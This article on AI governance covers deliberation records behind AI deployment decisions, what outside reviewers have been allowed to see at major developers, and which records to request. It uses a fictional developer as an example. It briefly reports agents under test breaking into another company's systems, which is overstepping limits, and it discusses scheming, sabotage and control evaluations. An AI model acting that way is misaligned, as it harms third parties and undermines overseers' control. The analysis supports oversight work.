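# Internal deliberation records and recorded dissent behind AI deployment decisions

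## What deliberation records are and what they could show

A deliberation record is any document or message that people make while arguing over a decision, such as minutes, memos, drafts, votes or chat threads. AI developers produce these records when they make a deployment decision, which is a decision to put a model into use, either publicly or inside the company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to certain real-world tasks as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal and external deployment as separate stages with separate precautions.

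The public sees little of this paperwork and usually gets only the developer's own account of why the model is safe enough. A reviewer is an outside person or body that examines such claims under contract or by law. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether reviewers should also see the records behind the account.

### Safety cases and capability thresholds

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Test results or other evidence support narrow claims, which are supposed to imply one broad claim. The practice comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

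*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) sets out the logic of the safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of a top human operator and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own position as an AI system under test and supervision. Tests on stand-in tasks indicate that the model lacks at least one of the two. The conclusion follows logically from these premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them.

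Few safety arguments for AI are this explicit. OpenAI's September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, describes policies under which developers test for such abilities during training and before and after deployment, and halt if their safeguards fall short. Some developers also set a lower threshold as an early warning. According to Barrett and colleagues, when a Google DeepMind model stays below this "alert threshold," the company also clears the models it builds before its next regular round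 of tests, so a single ruling can cover several systems.

Such rulings are debatable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerned the danger that AI systems speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

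### The records of one invented decision

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, has trained a model and hopes to start selling access to it on March 20. Larkfield's policy sets a capability threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if it breaks into at least six of twelve practice networks without human help.

The testing team reports on March 2. Its evaluation summary gives the result, four networks out of twelve, and records that the testers stopped every attempt after eight hours. Two days later the head of safety writes a one-page threshold determination, the recorded ruling on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Four is fewer than six, so the model has not reached the threshold and can be released with ordinary safeguards.

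A deployment committee of five meets on March 6. The minutes list who attended, mention a twenty-minute discussion of the determination, and record a vote of four to one for release. They don't include the reason for the vote against.

On March 9, an engineer who has read the minutes writes to the head of safety, objecting that three of the eight failed attempts were still making progress when time ran out. If those three had succeeded, the count would have been seven and the model would have reached the threshold. The engineer wants a rerun with a two-day limit. The head of safety replies the next day that an intruder who stayed for two days would probably set off alarms in a real network, and that a rerun would delay the launch by more than a week. Larkfield will do the rerun after release. The objection and reply together make up recorded dissent, which is an objection written down at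 the time, with its author's name or role, its grounds and the answer it received.

The last step is sign-off, recorded in the sign-off chain, an ordered list of approvers with dates and conditions. The head of safety and the head of product approve the release on March 11, the head of safety on the condition that the rerun take place within thirty days. The chief executive approves it on March 12. The form the chief executive sees has the evaluation summary, the determination and the minutes attached, but not the objection or the reply.

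On March 20 Larkfield releases the model and publishes a safety case in which every line is accurate. It reports four networks out of twelve, mentions the eight-hour limit in a sentence on methods, and describes how the company will monitor customers for misuse.

Parts of this trail have real counterparts. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarizes the procedure that OpenAI was putting in place in September 2026 for training runs. One colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. This procedure applies to training, before any deployment decision, but it would leave behind an objection, a reply and a set of approvals much like Larkfield's.

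Timing separates deliberation records from other material a developer may hand over. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the company supplied existing internal materials, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. Answers written for a reviewer, even honest ones, are not deliberation records, because nobody had them while the decision was open. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists a draft of an internal review among its evidence. That draft is closer to a deliberation record because it shows what one part of the company thought of another part's argument before outsiders weighed in.

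### Three questions for a reviewer

A reviewer with the Larkfield file might want to know whether the safety argument is sound, whether it influenced the decision, and whether the decision-makers knew of the objections. The reviewer might be able to answer the first question from the published safety case, but not the other two.

An outsider can judge much of an argument's soundness from the published text alone. A specialist who read Larkfield's sentence on methods would wonder about the eight-hour limit without hearing of the engineer. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the DeepMind safety case this way. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little input from the company, and found a weak premise. DeepMind had argued that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans. The reviewers countered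 with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes.

The same team also found gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. A developer could fill such gaps by providing more technical detail, without disclosing any minutes. Similarly, anyone able to read Larkfield's test logs would see the three unfinished attempts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who wrote *Review of the "Misalignment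 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, worked only from the company's internal report and called the result "relatively lightweight".

The text of a published safety case cannot show whether it influenced the decision to deploy. Larkfield's safety case is dated March 20. The committee may have had a draft on March 6 and voted because of it. Or a writer may have assembled it on March 13, after the last signature, from whatever supported a launch date that the sales team had fixed in January. That would make it a post hoc argument, a justification assembled after the decision it is said to support. The published text could be identical in both cases, but dated drafts might show which one happened.

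Barrett and colleagues met the same limit. They read the safety case alongside DeepMind's safety policy and the model's public documentation, but could not establish whether the company had used the case in its deployment decision for Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research. Their uncertainty reflects how much an outsider can learn from published documents, even after months of careful work, and is not evidence that DeepMind ignored its own argument.

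The Larkfield records only partly show who knew of the objection. The head of safety knew of it and answered it. The committee could not have known of it when it voted, because the engineer wrote three days later. The chief executive signed a form without the objection attached, though the head of safety may have raised it in conversation. Records like these narrow the possibilities and help identify whom to interview, but they seldom prove what someone knew.

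The answers to these questions can also differ. An argument written after the decision may be sound, and a committee that has read every objection may still approve a dangerous model. Soundness matters for the model being released now, while influence and knowledge matter mostly for the next one. If Larkfield would have launched whatever the tests showed, its good result this time was luck, and its procedure offers no protection when the result is bad.

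### The dispute

People who want reviewers to see deliberation records worry that a company could have an excellent safety case and still approve a deployment without seriously considering refusal. They think only the records of the argument can expose such a rubber stamp. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that cover a developer's safety decision-making as well as its models, with access to governance records and staff interviews. They observe that outsiders can rarely determine from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Policy documents are not enough either. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) classes safety policies and organization charts as structural information, and incident records and staff interviews as operational. Larkfield's policy could require a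 committee vote, and the company could comply fully without any committee member having thought hard about the decision.

The case for access to deliberation records is stronger because a developer that writes its own threshold can also reinterpret it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects that developers would treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it technically was not. In both cases the decision would rest on the developer's judgment, and readers could not tell from the published threshold how the developer had exercised it.

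The opposing view is that an argument should be judged on its evidence, because the quality of a committee's deliberation does not change whether the model is safe. Reviewers also have limited time, and reading minutes leaves them less of it for test logs. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers some of the best support for this view, though Cotra's own target is reliance on opaque judgment. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since the science of loss-of-control risk is young and companies do not yet make structured claims that can be cleanly verified or falsified. If that is right, better evidence should come first, and well-kept minutes might make a judgment look rigorous when nobody knows how to check it.

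A second objection is that outside access could make people less candid. The engineer at Larkfield wrote plainly to one colleague. An engineer who expected outsiders to read the message might have softened it, phoned instead or let the matter go. This is known as the chilling effect, in which people say or write less because they expect outsiders to read it or expect to be punished. If the effect is strong, access damages the candid deliberation it is meant to reveal, and both the committee and the reviewer lose a warning. A later section covers evidence from other institutions on how strong the effect is in practice.

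Much of the disagreement is about what a review should certify. Good technical evidence may be enough to judge a single model, and deliberation records then add little beyond pointers to weak spots. But to judge whether a developer can be trusted to decide well when no outsider is checking, reviewers need some view of how it decides. The case for access is therefore stronger where developers make many decisions that no reviewer examines individually, as they may with internal deployment.

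### Access for reviewers and release to the public

A developer can show a document to a few reviewers under a confidentiality agreement without publishing it, though both sides sometimes argue as if secrecy and publication were the only choices. Brundage and colleagues base their proposal on such limited disclosure. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full audit report, and everyone else would receive a summary or a redacted version. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar rationale for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access to some internal systems, staff and documents. Because some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, evaluators look at it and report their conclusions.

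The drawback is that the public has to take the reviewer's word. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4, 2026. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called the missing material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, accepted that there was a case for not publishing such material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary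 committee in confidence. He asked again on that basis and set a deadline of December 11.

That exchange concerned research data, but Byrne's distinction also applies to minutes and objections, and it changes the strength of the arguments on each side. The engineer at Larkfield might write as frankly for three reviewers sworn to confidentiality as for the head of safety, but quite differently for a newspaper. Confidentiality also reduces commercial worries, though it doesn't remove them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the negotiations who said developers feared that embedded evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals.

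## What outside reviewers of AI developers have been allowed to see

Outside reviewers have learned much more about how AI models behave inside the companies that build them than about how people there make decisions. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a few reviewers read unpublished reports, question staff and work on company premises. The reviewers' accounts describe model transcripts and monitoring systems at length but contain little about memos, votes or objections.

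*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written largely at the research organization GovAI, divides the access a reviewer might have into infrastructure, personnel and documentation. Infrastructure includes monitoring systems, training environments and internal models. Personnel access can mean interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings or messaging channels. The paper's examples of documentation are assessment results, agent logs and incident reports. At Larkfield, the invented developer of the previous section, a reviewer with infrastructure access would have found the three unfinished hacking attempts. To find the engineer's objection, the reviewer would have needed access to messages, or an interview with someone who knew of it. The committee's minutes would count as documentation, although they are not among the paper's summary examples.

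### METR's work at Anthropic up to March 2026

METR's access has varied from one review of Anthropic's risk reports to the next. In 2025 it could interview key employees, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report. When it reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, METR had five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

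Comparing the draft internal review with its final version could show which of the staff's criticisms were dropped. METR lists the draft but not a final version among its evidence, so it may not have been able to make that comparison.

Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. This gives readers who cannot see the redacted text the opinion of someone who has. But the redacted passages come from a finished report, so they would not show what staff argued about before finishing it.

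In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. It produced a 26-page report for Anthropic. METR (2026) disclosed that only some of its own staff received a copy, with redactions, so the embedded researcher's colleagues had limited means of checking the work. According to the public summary, the exercise found several new vulnerabilities but none that severely undermined the major claims in the Opus 4.6 report. The pilot examined a technical system, and the summary does not indicate that it also covered the decisions of the people who ran that system.

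### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

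OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts that the investigators read were from July 7 or later. The original plan was a single two-day visit, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put its datasets together, and the company invited them back for August 5 and 6. They pointed out gaps in the data in their second report, and on August 15 and 16 OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The extra time allowed them to correct at least one mistake. They had taken a recurring term in the agents' messages for a phase of a project, and learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent.

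The investigators obtained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI employees answered questions and collected data. The scope excluded the company's own investigation, its planned fixes, and earlier incidents during training. METR's seven questions dealt with what the agents had done and why, not with how OpenAI's staff had weighed the risks of the tests or who had approved them. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the model involved or get infrastructure data directly.

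OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account, but it had agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of the work. Where OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers about the gap. METR stated on the cover that, apart from the gaps it had noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. One noted gap was in the quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private report had more than 100 verbatim extracts, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

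A redaction statement places little burden on a developer and helps readers a lot, provided they trust the reviewer to complain when necessary. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for its experiments. It also admitted to a non-financial conflict of interest. While drafting and negotiating redactions, its staff were aware that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected some of their judgment calls. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but any reviewer who works by invitation faces the same pressure, which would probably be stronger if the findings concerned the decisions of the executives who issue the invitations.

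### The promises of September 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of these principles was to give developers time to fix problems before a reviewer publishes them.

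Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, welcomed the promises. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on developers' decisions. Model transcripts can't show how much a finding influenced a decision. To judge that, a reviewer would have to see who received the finding, what they said about it and what they decided.

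METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the one whose redactions Byrne challenged, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the results in November, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that they had raised concern about how close leading companies were to AI that builds its own more powerful successors. NPR's brief account does not mention whether METR read staff messages or committee papers. Anthropic had pledged employee-level access, but that does not show which records METR opened.

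### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Their assignments differ considerably.

- **Apollo Research** planned to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI promised selected models, training data, test results, records of interventions in training, and researchers who could explain the context.
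- **METR** is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It can set its own priorities within that run and will see the monitoring records. The two sides have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is to review OpenAI's alignment tests over six weeks from early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff may read selected tests, many transcripts and "safety case documentation".
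- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

Two items on these lists might reveal something about human decisions. Records of interventions in training could show what staff changed and perhaps why. Safety case documentation could include drafts. It could also give Transluce the dissenting reports that OpenAI's procedure for training runs requires, along with the replies to them, but Transluce does not specify what the phrase covers.

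### From a conversation to a published finding

OpenAI controls who takes part on both sides. It reviews and approves the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also approves in advance which OpenAI employees Apollo's assessors may talk to, though the assessors can ask to speak to more. If anyone else at the company approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee with an objection therefore cannot discuss it with them in any depth without the company knowing, which might deter some staff after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

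Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors also have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another. They can request other kinds of information. OpenAI decides whether to grant each of Transluce's requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. This gives Transluce some leverage if it asks for deliberation records, such as the internal comments on a safety case, because readers would at least learn of a refusal.

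According to Apollo's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose Apollo were reviewing Larkfield under this rule, and the engineer mentioned the three unfinished attempts. Apollo could confirm them from the test logs and publish the finding without Larkfield's attestation. But the engineer's written objection, and the reply that a rerun would delay the launch, exist only in messages that Apollo could not read. Apollo would need Larkfield to confirm that exchange, and Larkfield could decline. As long as reviewers cannot read messages, the attestation rule therefore hinders findings about decisions much more than findings about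 models.

The rule does have a reasonable purpose. An employee may be mistaken or know only part of what happened, and a company should have a chance to correct errors before publication. A formal attestation also commits the company to a statement, which an anonymous remark does not. If OpenAI blocks a finding, Apollo can tell readers that it did, though they may never learn what the finding was.

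OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms protect the reviewer better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI could redact anything non-public. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can also disclose whether restrictions affected its conclusions. However, it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a developer's decisions about deploying such models get the least outside scrutiny.

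Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. It could therefore compare them with what management had told it, which the public could not do.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

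Critics found these terms much narrower than Altman's promise. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees point out what a reviewer has missed. Actual employees normally have Slack and can discuss company business with colleagues who haven't been pre-approved. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

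OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to meet other employees and could get company statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right, since assessors can have deep access to models but very little access to staff discussions. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily and had chosen credible partners, but judged that the program did not meet Altman's commitment.

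By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed even about the narrower terms. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterization of the access the company had initially intended and objected to a public statement while talks were continuing. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). The talks had not ended by December 5. An announced list of access is thus weak evidence of what a reviewer will actually see, and the reviewer's own account of requests and refusals is better evidence.

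Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators working on site will come across sensitive information by accident, and that companies may fear evaluators will discover improprieties that carry legal risk. Access to a company-wide messaging system makes both more likely. They suggest supervising evaluators, restricting what they take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor. A developer could also open only the channels in which staff discussed the model under review, which would be less risky than opening all of Slack.

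Their own standard is that evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They also want developers to grant further requests unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluators that reason. This would go well beyond the November terms, but it might still leave out the minutes of a deployment committee. The access depends on which employee is chosen for comparison, and a senior researcher does not necessarily see those minutes.

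Every engagement so far has depended on the developer's consent. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. An auditor checking whether a company followed its framework might have more reason to ask for threshold determinations and sign-offs than one studying a model's behavior.

### The engagements compared

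"Not stated" means that the accounts described above leave the point open.

| Engagement | Documents | Staff | Messages between staff | Minutes | Publication rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, 2025 | Existing internal materials | Interviews and written answers | Not stated | Not stated | Review published; redaction terms not stated |
| METR, review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 report | Five redacted passages; draft internal review | Answers to more than two dozen questions | Not stated | Not stated | Review published; redaction terms not stated |
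| METR, review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | Full unredacted report | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | METR could assess Anthropic's redactions in public |
| METR, pilot at Anthropic, March 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Public summary; full report to Anthropic, redacted copy to some METR staff |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts | Answered questions and collected data | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI could redact non-public information; METR added a redaction statement |
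| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Research evidence, much of it redacted in public | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Main risk conclusions public; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Training data, test results, intervention records; scope in dispute | Pre-approved employees; others once OpenAI is informed | No internal Slack, according to Von Arx | Not stated | Two reports; redaction of confidential information; attestation rule |
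| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | No internal Slack, according to Von Arx | Not stated | Will publish findings as work proceeds; redaction terms not stated |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Training and test transcripts; monitoring records | Not stated | No internal Slack, according to Von Arx | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Selected tests, transcripts, safety case documentation | Not stated | No internal Slack, according to Von Arx | Not stated | Editorial control; redaction of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |

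## Which records to ask for

A request for records is better if it names a document and the person who should hold it, because a request for "all relevant records" leaves the developer to decide what is relevant. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can help reviewers write specific requests, since they describe how each company decides on deployment and some of the documents it produces in the process.

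### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards before it advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The file on a release should therefore contain both reports, the recommendation and leadership's answer. A rejected recommendation would be especially valuable because it would show that executives overruled their advisers.

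The Safety and Security Committee can also stop a release, under agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes this as a power to require safeguards "up to and including halting model releases". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had on many other occasions asked for more information or data before its final review. A reviewer can ask for the two formal requests and OpenAI's replies.

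It is less clear who prepares the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that no one disputed that different leaders now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Several people may therefore be responsible for the threshold determinations for a single model, so a reviewer should ask Jain for a complete list of those determinations.

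The rules were changing too, so a request should cover the version of each policy in force on the day of the decision and the name of whoever held each role that day. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers Californian and European legal requirements and has a chapter on who is responsible for managing risk.

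### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Its experts draft the report and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer receive the draft and the colleagues' feedback, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and which deployments can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

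The board and the trust do not normally have to approve the report, but they must if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. A reviewer should therefore check how heavily the case relied on this argument.

The internal feedback is probably the most useful deliberation record that the policy creates, because it gathers objections in one place and the policy specifies who receives them. But the policy does not guarantee it to outside reviewers, who get the Risk Report, redacted only for legal reasons, and some answers to follow-up questions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators "employee-like access". That wouldn't necessarily include the feedback, because although at least 200 employees receive the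 full Risk Report, the policy guarantees the feedback only to the two decision-makers, the board and the trust.

Since Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report for every release, a reviewer interested in one model also needs the officer's approval of that deployment. The policy does not specify the form of this approval or require minutes of the two decision-makers' discussion. When Anthropic deploys certain powerful models internally between reports, it has to explain in the next report how it made those decisions and whether they still look reasonable. Because that explanation is written after the decisions, the reviewer should ask for the original approval as well. The section on review before internal deployment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good place to look for the names of the forms and approvers.

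### Who decides at Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) calls its main capability thresholds "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before external deployment, based on a risk assessment and a safety case. For thresholds concerning AI research, the same requirement applies to high-risk internal deployment.

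The framework does not identify this governance function. Its governance chapter is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures but no committee or officer. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the chapter "thin". Google (2026) says in its yearly account of its responsible AI work that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and that the AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet directors, complements the forum. The forum is probably the function the framework refers to. A reviewer should ask Google to confirm this and to explain whether the council can overrule the forum.

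Some of Google's most important decisions may not look like deployment decisions. Under the framework, a model that reaches no threshold automatically counts as an acceptable risk, so deciding whether it has reached one can settle whether the risk is acceptable. Google may also judge that an updated model has not changed enough to need a new assessment. If a model sets off an early warning but still seems far from the critical level, Google's response can include changing the warning threshold. A reviewer should ask for the records of all these decisions. A reviewer can also request by name the "record of adherence" mentioned in the framework, which Google may draw on in its annual review of the framework.

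### Five requests, in order

A reviewer should begin with records that reveal a lot without exposing what people said in confidence. The approval log fits because approvers expect others to see their names and the dates of their approvals. Message threads are much longer and contain half-formed thoughts, jokes and private matters. Starting with the log narrows later requests and sometimes makes them unnecessary.

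| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | Less intrusive substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log and sign-off chain | Who approved, when, on what conditions and with which papers attached | That the approvers read the papers or had no doubts | A signed statement of dates, roles, conditions and attachments |
| Threshold determinations, with drafts | What evidence the authors cited and how their conclusion changed | Why it changed, or whether the evidence was correct | The final text, a dated list of drafts and a summary of the changes |
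| Objections and replies | That a particular person received a warning and how they answered | That the objector was right, or that silent colleagues agreed | Copies that give roles instead of names |
| Minutes | Who attended and what the committee formally considered | What people left out of the minutes | The extract on one model, which the reviewer reads on site |
| Message threads | Who knew of a problem, and what reasons colleagues gave each other | What people said aloud | Interviews, or written answers to specific questions |

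A reviewer reading Larkfield's log would see that the chief executive's papers lacked the engineer's objection and that the head of safety had required a rerun of the hacking test. The reviewer could then ask for the result of the rerun, a quick way to check whether Larkfield enforces its conditions. The log should also cover decisions not to do something, such as skipping a test.

Drafts of a threshold determination matter most when the ruling has immediate consequences. OpenAI ruled in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had previously announced only that Astra might reach that level. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical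 model during development, even if the company does not plan to deploy it. Drafts could show whether staff had reached the same conclusion weeks earlier, and what evidence they were still waiting for. An early draft with the word "Critical" in it would not prove that OpenAI had delayed, because a careful team might write one to test the argument.

A reviewer also needs technical records of which safeguards were running, because even a complete set of drafts can mislead if the people who wrote them were wrong about the facts. As Constantin reported in another article, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its February verdict. If the people who reached that verdict did not know the filters were off, their drafts and minutes would contain a sincere discussion based on a false premise.

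Objections are useful only with their replies, since a warning alone does not show what the developer did about it. At Anthropic, a reviewer can look for both in the internal feedback on the Risk Report and in the company's system for reporting breaches of its policy, which staff can use anonymously. Anthropic has to document each report made through that system and its findings, and update the board every quarter. The quarterly updates are the better starting point because they may let a reviewer identify a relevant case without opening every employee's complaint.

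Minutes come fourth because they are often thin and may cover other business. Larkfield's minutes, for example, omit the reason for the one vote against release. Asking the person who cast that vote would be easier than searching the committee's email. The minutes are still worth requesting because they help establish which papers the committee had in front of it.

Message threads may hold the only record of an informal objection, so a reviewer should consider requesting them, but the request should specify people, dates and a question. At Larkfield, it could cover messages between the head of safety and the chief executive from March 9 to March 12, to establish whether the chief executive knew of the engineer's objection before signing. The reviewer could first ask both of them in writing, and read the messages only if their answers conflict or they cannot remember. If Larkfield's own staff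 run the search, they should report the search terms and the number of results. The reviewer should also ask Larkfield at the outset to keep the messages in case they are needed later.

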